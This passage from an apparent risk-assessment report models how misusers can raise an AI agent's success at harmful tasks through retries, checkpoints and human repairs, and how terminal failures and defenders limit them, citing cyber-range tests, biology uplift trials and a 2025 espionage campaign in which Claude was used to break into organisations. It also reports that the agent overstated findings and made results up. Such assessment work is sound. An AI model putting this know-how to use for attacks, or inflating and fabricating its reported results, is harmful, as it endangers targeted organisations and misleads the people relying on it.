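At $425 a run (five times $85), a success would have cost about $1,400 with the April version of Mythos Preview and about $700 with the May version. By comparison, 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. At the $12,500 ceiling, a success would have cost about $42,000 and $21,000 respectively, which a well-funded group could afford. These figures are estimates, because AISI had published no price for a run that finished The Last Ones when Crosley wrote in October. Anthropic's later Mythos 5 and 5.1 cost 60%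 less per token than Mythos Preview. The quickest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The cost per success is an average, so individual misusers may pay much more or less. At p = 0.3, about half would succeed within two attempts, while about 3% would spend $4,250 on ten straight failures. Retries also take time. The best run by Opus 4.6 took about ten hours (Bowley, 2026, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*), so ten such runs in sequence would take about four days.

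Using a cheaper model doesn't necessarily make a success cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not finish the range. If its true success rate were one in a thousand, a success would cost $1,190, about as much as with Mythos Preview, and if the rate were zero, no number of attempts would be enough. But a cheaper model can be better value if it has a reasonable chance of succeeding. The security-testing company XBOW found that an agent built on GPT-5.5 often matched or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost when given more time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An expert quoted by CyberScoop said this approach had not worked half a year earlier, when cheaper models got lost on long tasks.

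A misuser who cares only about money has reason to keep trying as long as a success is worth more than c/p. A low success rate then makes the harm more expensive but may not prevent it. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a search for software flaws in which 1,000 attempts cost less than $20,000 and found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Even if the other 999 attempts found nothing, the search was worthwhile for anyone who valued the bug at more than $20,000.

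### When tasks differ in difficulty

The retry formula applies to one task with one success rate. When tasks differ in difficulty, using their average success rate overstates what retries achieve. Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 60% chance of success against half of a group of targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is 30%, for which the formula gives a 97% chance of success within ten attempts. But ten attempts at each target would succeed against only about half of them.

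Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. They started from a puzzle. On a single task, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially, because each further attempt removes the same fraction of what remains. They confirmed this with a family of small models on 128 mathematics problems. Yet when researchers averaged over many problems, success improved much more slowly, following a power law:

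−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Once most tasks are solved, the left-hand side nearly equals the share still unsolved, so that share falls in proportion to k^(−b).

The power law arises because many tasks have success rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, it appears if and only if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The agent soon solves the easy tasks, and the average then depends on how many tasks are left that it almost never solves.

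A simple example shows how much this slows progress. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 50%, and the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts at each is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After nine attempts, 10% of the tasks remain unsolved, and after 99 attempts, 1% do. If every task had a 50% success rate, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine attempts.

In this example b equals 1, but real values can be lower. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.34 for a small Llama model on programming problems. At that value, halving the number of unsolved tasks takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

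An assessor can forecast this curve without making thousands of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates on individual tasks instead of extending the average curve, which reduced the error in b about tenfold on artificial data. The method is weakest on tasks that no attempt has solved, because after 100 failures an assessor can't tell whether the success rate is one in a thousand or zero.

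### One particular target or any target

These differences in difficulty hinder a misuser who needs one particular target far more than one who will accept any target. In the earlier example of stolen customer records, a group might want one company's records, or it might accept any company's.

The group that wants one company's records depends on the success rate against that company, which it doesn't know in advance. Each failure suggests that the target is hard. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2). That is 50% on the first attempt, 20% after three failures and about 8% after ten. The average number of attempts needed is infinite because nearly impossible targets dominate the average, though in practice the group would give up.

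A group that will take any company's records can move to a new target after each failure. Each new target gives it another 50% chance of success, so it needs two attempts on average. Its cost per success is c divided by the average success rate. An average over many tasks is therefore the right figure for this group, though it would be misleading for a single target.

Meir and colleagues proved that moving on to another problem after every failure solves the most problems when nobody knows beforehand which are hard. They compared this with working on each problem until the model solved it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, moving on took 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number of problems. On school mathematics, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems with one attempt at each. With the same total number of attempts, it solved 34% when it had to finish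 each problem before starting the next.

Switching to a new problem takes no effort in these tests, but an intruder needs a way into each new network. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside, so its success rates don't include the difficulty of getting in. If getting in takes more effort than attacking from inside, the intruder has a reason to try the same network several times.

### Whether the attempts are independent

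Evaluators reset the test environment before every attempt, but a failed attempt on a real target can lock an account or lead someone to fix the weakness the agent was using.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, offers a way to estimate how much dependence between attempts would matter. In this model, k correlated attempts are worth a smaller number of independent ones:

k_eff = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

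The constant κ sets how strong the correlation is. When κ is 0, every attempt counts in full. When it is 0.5, ten attempts count as about five, and the chance of success at p = 0.3 falls from 97% to 83%. When it is 1, ten attempts count as about three, and the chance falls to 65%.

The model is a convenient description but doesn't explain why attempts would be correlated. Levi found that it fits published results on mathematics and programming well, but so does a model in which attempts are independent and tasks differ in difficulty. An assessor therefore can't tell from the average curve alone whether correlated attempts or differences in difficulty are slowing progress. If the cause is difficulty, a misuser can avoid the slowdown by choosing easier targets.

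### Whether the misuser can recognise success

Someone who retries until an attempt works has to know when it has worked. This is easy with some harms, because stolen money arrives in an account and an agent that has taken over a network can use it. But a misuser may not know whether a forged document will fool the expert who examines it, or whether a design for a physical device will work until somebody builds it. They could have a successful result among twenty failures and be unable to pick it out.

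McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repairs, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

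Those scores gave a model credit if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on a set of medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A misuser who can't recognise success directly might use a checker, such as another AI model. Suppose the checker accepts a share f of the failed attempts and rejects a share g of the successful ones. If the misuser stops at the first result that the checker accepts, the chance that it is a real success is

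p(1 − g) / [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f]

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Running the agent more often raises the chance that the checker will accept something, but not the chance that an accepted result is genuine.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, includes error rates for two checkers of mathematical answers. A general language model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. A specialised model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table applies the formula to these rates, treating the general model's false positives as a share of wrong answers and its false negatives as a share of right ones.

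| Success rate per attempt | Accepted result is genuine: general model | Accepted result is genuine: specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 93% |
| 10% | 22% | 77% |
| 1% | 2% | 23% |

If attempts are easy to repeat, a misuser would do much better with the specialised model. Its false rejections mean the misuser needs about 1.6 times as many attempts to get a genuine result accepted, whereas trying again can't overcome the general model's false acceptances. The specialised model may do worse in practice, because researchers made the wrong answers in its test by corrupting right ones, and natural mistakes may be harder to spot. Either way, checking is least dependable when p is low, which is also when a misuser needs the most retries.

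*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a persistent gap in programming between what repeated attempts achieve with a perfect checker and with an imperfect one. The researchers could see this gap only because they judged the programs with stricter tests than the ones they had used to select them. They warn against treating an imperfect checker's verdict as the truth, so an assessor who measures what a misuser could achieve also needs stricter tests for judging attempts than for selecting them.

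Checking whether an attempt worked can also cost more than the attempt. If each check costs v, the cost per success rises to (c + v)/p. With attempts at $425, a success rate of 30% and a laboratory test at $10,000, each success costs about $35,000, compared with $1,400 when success is obvious without a test. Cheaper AI would barely reduce the $35,000, but a higher success rate would.

Failures may add costs beyond computing. On average, (1 − p)/p attempts fail before each success, or 2.3 when p is 0.3. If each failure cost the misuser a $1,000 account, that would add about $2,300 to the cost of a success, more than the cost of all the computing. A defended network might also shut the misuser out for good, which cannot happen on The Last Ones.

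### Buying a longer attempt instead of another one

A misuser can also spend extra money on making a single attempt longer. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allowed. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

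AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget would also allow 25 short attempts of 2 million tokens each. If every short attempt had a 5% chance of success on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, far more often than the single long attempt. But if the model always solved 5% of the tasks and never solved the rest, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%, and the long attempt would be much better. The assessor therefore needs to know whether short attempts fail because of random mistakes or because they run out of tokens.

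A failure caused by running out of tokens can look like a systematic deficit. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on six cyber tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. It solved five of them every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and all six every time without the limit.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that split the same number of tokens between them. The ten attempts count as a success if at least one succeeds. The figures in the table are averages over six models.

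| Benchmark | Kind of task | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Splitting the budget helped most with questions that the models answered without tools. The other three benchmarks require a series of actions, and a short attempt can end before the agent makes much progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the comparison covered only 12 problems.

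Extending each attempt eventually stops being good value, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent is stuck or has already made a fatal mistake. AISI found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget for each attempt grew. An assessor who calculates this cost at only one budget may therefore overestimate what the harm would cost a misuser, and should compare several budgets and use the lowest cost.

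It is unclear whether longer attempts at The Last Ones would still help the best models tested by May. In May, AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. But in June, McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, found that the newer version of Mythos Preview stopped improving within 100 million tokens, with a high average number of steps completed but not all 32. If they are right, a misuser with that model would gain little by doubling the length of an attempt, whereas a second attempt would raise the chance of success from 60% to 84%.

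## Allowing for steps a person repairs by hand

A misuser who reruns a failed agent from the start loses the steps it got right. On a long task, going back to the last checkpoint can raise the chance of success far more than full retries do. A person with the necessary skill can also do by hand a step that the agent can't.

### A chain of 32 steps

Suppose a task has 32 steps, as AISI's range The Last Ones does, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. If any wrong step ruins the result, the agent succeeds in 0.9³², or 3.4%, of its runs. Over three full runs, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

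If someone checks every step and lets the agent try it up to three times, the agent will fail all three tries at a given step only once in a thousand. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.999³², or about 97%. Without these checks, a misuser would need to run the whole task 99 times to have the same chance of at least one complete success.

For a chain of n steps, with success rate p at each step and up to r tries, the chances of success are

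Whole runs: 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^r

Checked steps: [1 − (1 − p)^r]ⁿ

Retrying a single checked step succeeds with the already high probability p, whereas retrying a whole run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, which is tiny when n is large.

Checking also saves work. An agent that repeats each failed step until it succeeds makes about 36 step attempts per completed task. The average rises to about 281 if the misuser goes back to step one after every mistake, and to about 930 if mistakes are noticed only at the end of a run.

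A person doesn't have to check every step. The table shows what happens when checkpoints are further apart and the agent gets up to three tries at each stretch between them.

| Steps between checkpoints | Number of stretches | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 10% |
| 16 | 2 | 21% |
| 8 | 4 | 44% |
| 4 | 8 | 72% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% |
| 1 | 32 | 97% |

Even the closest checking could take little time. At five minutes a check, 36 checks take three hours, while an expert would need about 20 hours to do The Last Ones by hand.

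Checkpoints raise the chance of success more when failures are spread across many steps than when they are concentrated in one. The April version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard, each would have a success rate of about 96.3%, and a second try at each failed step would raise the chance of finishing from 30% to about 96%. If a single step caused all the failures, a second try at that step would raise the chance of finishing to only 51%, the same as allowing a second full run. The true figure probably lies between these, and an assessor can narrow the range by recording where each attempt failed.

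The checks also have to catch the mistakes. If they miss one in five, the 97% in the first example falls to 49%, because each missed mistake stays in the chain and ruins the result.

### When the agent cannot do one of the steps

Suppose the agent always fails at step 20 but does the other 31 steps as before. Its chance of completing the task is then zero, and neither retries nor checks can raise it if the person checking can't do step 20 either. A person who can reliably do step 20 brings the chance back to about 97% if someone still checks the other steps, but only to 3.8% if no one does.

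Partial skill helps a lot if the person can try again. Someone who manages step 20 half the time and gets three tries raises the chance of completing the task to about 85%. If the agent lacks two skills, though, the misuser has to find both, because a helper with only one doesn't change the result.

Project Fetch, a robotics exercise at Anthropic, is a harmless example. Its last task was to program a robot to retrieve a beach ball by itself. Claude got the robot behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but couldn't control it well enough to succeed. The volunteers who got that far failed for the same reason. Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, who had more robotics experience than the volunteers, completed the task. It also thought that current Claude models could very likely do so with more time and better supporting software. If so, Claude's failure was partly due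 to insufficient elicitation.

Correction therefore removes random slips if someone or something can detect them. It makes up for a systematic deficit only if the person has the missing skill or can get it elsewhere, for example from another model.

### Whether splitting a task makes failure more likely

Some people on discussion forums have argued that splitting a long task among several agents makes success less likely. Hamilton found that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, and they infer that handing each part to a fresh agent resets the rate to its high starting level.

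In their example, an agent with a 40-hour time horizon and a shape parameter k of 0.7 is given a 160-hour task. A single agent completes the task 16% of the time. If ten agents each take a 16-hour part, each succeeds 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but it allows only one try at each part and includes no checks. The next table adds checks and allows up to three tries at the whole task or at each part. It assumes that the checks never reject correct work.

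| How the agents do the task | One try, no checks | Up to three tries, perfect checks | Up to three tries, checks miss one failure in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one piece | 16% | 41% | 34% |
| In ten parts | 2.6% | 75% | 37% |

With perfect checks, splitting the task nearly doubles the chance of success despite the fresh starts. It also reduces the average work needed from about 410 hours' worth to about 220, if failed tries run to their full length. With checks that miss one failure in five, splitting hardly raises the chance of success, because a missed mistake in any of the ten parts spoils the whole task.

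The premise is also uncertain, because the apparent fall in the failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If the failure rate within each task is constant, a fresh agent has no disadvantage, and splitting the task does not lower the chance of success even without checks. A checkpoint also doesn't require a fresh agent, since the same agent can often continue with its notes. The forum argument is a reason to doubt large teams of unsupervised agents, but it doesn't apply to a misuser who can check each part.

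### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail how misusers supervised an agent. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored, using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations and steal information. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

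Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. It put people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. The operators had also built the software that coordinated the agents, and it is unclear whether the estimate includes that work.

The company didn't say how many decisions people made, but it named three kinds. People decided whether the agent could move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether it could use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take and keep. They also chose the targets. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%.

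These decisions worked as checkpoints, because an operator reviewed Claude's findings before approving the next stage. Claude also kept written records throughout, so the operators could resume after an interruption without having to work out what it had already done.

The operators had good reason to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and occasionally made results up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, which it considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In this campaign, the false results slowed the attackers down but did not stop them. Some were probably easy to catch, since the attackers could test login details by trying them.

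Anthropic's account is weaker evidence about missing skills. In its examples, people reviewed and approved the agent's work, but no operator did a technical step that Claude could not do. An assessor also can't use the account to work out how often a supervised agent succeeds, because Anthropic did not say how many of the failed intrusions were due to Claude's mistakes, the targets' defences or the company's account bans. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so its account may omit work they did by hand or with other models.

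### Misuse cases from 2026

Later cases involve a wider range of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm that include cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. According to CyberScoop, the operations include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, breaches linked to the ShinyHunters hacking group, and work by a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws.

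According to CyberScoop's summary, AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, agents also supply skills that people lack. A novice and an agent can then complete a task that neither could do alone, provided that each can do the steps the other can't. An assessor who checks only whether the agent has every necessary skill will miss this possibility.

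In another study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that "orchestration" had replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk users. Orchestration presumably means how well users organised the AI's work into a larger operation. That fits the 32-step example, where most of the gain comes from arranging checks and repeating failed steps. But the study covers only people Anthropic caught, and those who organised their work best may have been the hardest to catch.

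The September cases are not a representative sample either. The radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic described them as the most notable and novel activity it had found. They show that people of varied skill are working with AI models to do harm, but not how often they succeed or how much worse the person or the model would do alone.

### Trials with people and AI

Controlled trials can measure what a person and an AI achieve together because the researchers decide who gets which help. Most measure "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what people can do. To judge how far a person can make up for an agent's failures, an assessor also needs to know how much a person improves what the agent can do.

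METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

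Both groups had a model, so this figure measures the benefit of using a better model, not the benefit of adding a person. It also comes from a single task, on which participants could improve the result gradually. On a task with one impossible step, a faster model might not have changed the outcome.

Comparing two models does avoid a problem that has made other trials hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat an earlier trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down by 20%. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refuse may well be the ones who benefit most, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up. The researchers also couldn't reliably measure working time for people who ran several agents at once.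 An assessor who compares expert help with no help is less likely to face refusals, because nobody has to give up AI, but would still have difficulty measuring working time.

In biology, the question is whether AI can help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Knowledge tests had raised concern that it could. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But answering such questions well doesn't by itself show that a model can help an untrained person carry out an experiment.

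Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They could try each task as often as time and materials allowed. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

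| Outcome | With AI and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's success rate in cell culture was significantly higher, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. The AI group as a whole also finished that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. A model they fitted afterwards to all the results estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, called this a positive trend.

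So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI may therefore still have helped novices with the hardest tasks, although the result makes a very large benefit from these models less likely.

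Hong and colleagues suggest that success rates may have been low because novices didn't know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask the right follow-up question. On one task the models often made mistakes, and participants with AI requested their materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right ones. Trying again is of limited use to someone who can't tell which part went wrong. Participants may also not have known how to use the models well. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

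The results would probably differ with other people or newer models. An expert might have caught the mistakes that novices missed, and the models date from mid-2025, with better ones released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. But the trial was easier than real misuse in other respects, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one project.

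AI helped novices much more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. The AI group did better on tasks relevant to biological security and also outperformed experts. Both studies appeared in February 2026, so progress in AI alone is unlikely to explain their different results. The physical work may explain much of the gap. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling skills are easier to learn by watching someone. An assessor should therefore not use a result from computer-based tasks to estimate success on a pathway that includes laboratory work.

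### Three success rates to measure

For each harm pathway, the assessor should measure how often the agent succeeds alone, with a novice's help and with an expert's help. Comparing the three rates indicates what kind of failure limits the agent. The table applies this comparison to the 32-step chain. This assumes that helpers check every step, that the agent gets up to three tries at each, and that an expert who has the skill the agent lacks always does that step correctly.

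| What holds the agent back | Nobody helping | Novice helping | Expert helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips that anyone can spot | 3.4% | 97% | 97% |
| Slips that only an expert can spot | 3.4% | 3.4% | 97% |
| A missing skill that the expert has | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| A missing skill that the expert also lacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first case, the agent's low success rate when working alone provides almost no protection against a misuser who is willing to supervise it. In the second and third cases, the protection depends on how many experts would help a misuser and for how long. The agent's failure protects people from a skilled group only in the last case, and even then a different expert or a better model might have the missing skill.

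The most relevant column depends on who acts in the harm pathway. A moderately skilled criminal group falls between the novice and the expert, so the assessor should choose helpers with similar skills or treat the two rates as a range. For a state-sponsored group, the expert column is the most relevant. For an agent that acts against its instructions without anyone misusing it, the most relevant rate is the one without a helper.

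The comparison is fair only if all three groups use the same tasks, model and computing budget, and if the assessor assigns helpers to tasks at random. Measuring how often the expert succeeds without the agent would also help. If an expert can do the whole task alone in the same time, a high success rate for the pair is weak evidence that the agent helped.

Helpers should record each time they step in, what they did and how long it took. Telling the agent to repeat a step is evidence of a slip, whereas doing the step for it may point to a deficit. The time matters because an expert who spends ten minutes checking each attempt could supervise many in a day, while one who has to do half the work could not.

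Trials with people are expensive, and the biology trial shows that even a large one can establish little when few participants finish. Recording the furthest step each participant reaches gets more information from a small sample. An assessor can also test the agent without recruiting helpers, by starting it from a correct solution to all the earlier steps and measuring its success rate at the next one. If it never completes a step from a correct start, a person would probably have to do that step. These rates may overstate the agent's success in practice, because real earlier work can contain unnoticed mistakes.

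## Finding where one failure ends the attempt

Retries and manual repairs help a misuser only while another try is possible. A terminal failure rules out another try because someone has caught the misuser, the attempt used up something scarce, or the target has changed.

A company that notices an intruder can shut off the access, and the police may eventually arrest someone. A failed attempt can also use up the only stolen login that worked, or a material that took months to obtain. The company may also repair the weakness an agent was exploiting without ever learning who was behind the attempt. These losses differ in size, because a repair closes one route into one target, while an arrest ends everything the misuser was doing.

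### The chance of eventual success

Let d be the chance that a failed attempt is terminal, and S the chance that a misuser who never gives up eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the misuser can continue with probability 1 − d and is then back at the start. So

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / [p + d(1 − p)]

| Success rate per attempt (p) | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
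|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 75% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

If no failure is terminal, an agent with any chance of success eventually succeeds. With a 30% chance of success per try (p = 0.3), the chance of eventual success falls to 81% if one failure in ten is terminal and to 46% if half are. With a 1% chance per try (p = 0.01) and half of failures terminal (d = 0.5), it is only 2%.

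The odds of success against a terminal failure are p to d(1 − p), which is close to p to d when p is small. Random slips therefore protect people when d is large compared with p. A 1% chance that a failure is terminal halves the eventual success rate of an agent that succeeds on 1% of its tries, but makes almost no difference to one that succeeds on 60%. Even if every failure is terminal, the second agent still has a 60% chance of success.

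Defenders can also interrupt an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, so they lower p as well as raising d. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts on an undefended network but only 30% when defenders are responding, and half of its failures are terminal. Its chance of eventually succeeding against the defenders is 46%. An assessor who took p from the undefended network and changed only d would get 75%.

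Retrying single steps also helps less when a failure can end the whole attempt. Checkpoints save the misuser's work, but they don't hide mistakes from the target. In the earlier example of a 32-step task, an agent that got each step right 90% of the time, with up to three tries at each, finished 97% of the time. If each failed step has a 10% chance of ending the attempt, that falls to 69%, and if the chance is 50%, it falls to 18%.

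### When a misuser has many targets

Losing one target matters little to a misuser who has plenty of others. If a terminal failure loses the misuser only that target, the agent with a 2% chance of eventual success (p = 0.01 and d = 0.5) has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once across 100 such targets. The misuser would make about two attempts per target, or roughly 200 in all. These would cost about $17,000 at $85 a run, AISI's figure for a long run with Claude Opus.

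But a misuser may lose more than the target if a terminal failure exposes their identity or leads the provider of the AI model to close their account. The same formula then applies, with targets in place of attempts.

| Chance that losing a target ends the whole campaign | Chance of at least one success among 100 targets |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 100% | 2% |

An assessor should therefore ask what a misuser's attempts have in common. In the 2025 espionage campaign, all the intrusions Anthropic saw ran through accounts it could ban, so one discovery affected about 30 targets. A group running a downloadable model doesn't depend on such accounts. A misuser may also lose many targets at once if the first company to notice an attack warns the others, and the 86% is then too high.

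According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI-driven attacks, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly already used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August. But a misuser who needs one particular organisation's data gains nothing from the other 99 targets, so the chance of success stays at 2%.

### What ranges without defenders leave out

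On AISI's range The Last Ones, d is zero by design. AISI stated in April that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. It therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI recorded the alerts but left them out of the scores. It had also installed protective software without configuring it to block anything, according to passages from its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that a commenter quoted in dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

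AISI planned to follow this with ranges that include active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy, which it reported on in December, met part of that aim. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no deliberately planted attack route. It had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding, as Thesis9 points out. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

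The automated controls did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra. It never failed, so its runs can't show how defenders would respond to a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs can't show this either, because nobody was there to respond when it failed. An assessor can use the p measured on such a range as a rough upper limit for the same network with defenders, but has to get d from another source.

### Tests against active defenders

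A few studies have put a defender on the network, usually another AI agent. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without a defender, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. On two of the test networks, the attacker had an hour to capture "flags", markers that stand for the data an intruder would want.

| Range | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender with control of every machine |
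|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The defenders got the zeros mostly by shutting the network down. On the larger range, they set the firewalls to refuse all traffic, which made every server unreachable. A real company could not do that and stay in business. The agents defending single machines sometimes locked themselves out too. These results are evidence that a well-prepared defender can lower p, but we can learn little from them about how often a defender catches an attacker who has made a mistake.

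Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic ranges from a company that runs exercises for armed forces and businesses. On a military range, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed but none against a defender. On a business range, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace. On the business range, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus did, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

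Many of the same researchers used these two ranges again in June to measure stealth directly. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told Opus 4.6 to imitate five known state-backed hacking groups. They ran each imitation against each of two defending models on both ranges, for 20 runs in total. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, and the researchers recorded how long the defender took to notice anything.

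| Range | Defender noticed the attacker | Defender never noticed | No usable measurement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 7 runs | 3 runs | 0 runs | Attacker won all 10 |
| Military | 6 runs | 1 run | 3 runs | Attacker won none of 10 |

Balassone and colleagues concluded that detection time was a poor predictor of the outcome. The fastest detection came after eight minutes, but the attacker in that run still took every machine, including the defender's own. In another run, the attacker controlled the whole business network within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. The outcome depended most on whether the defender had changed the preset passwords on its security tools beforehand, and whether the network's layout kept an intruder in one part of it.

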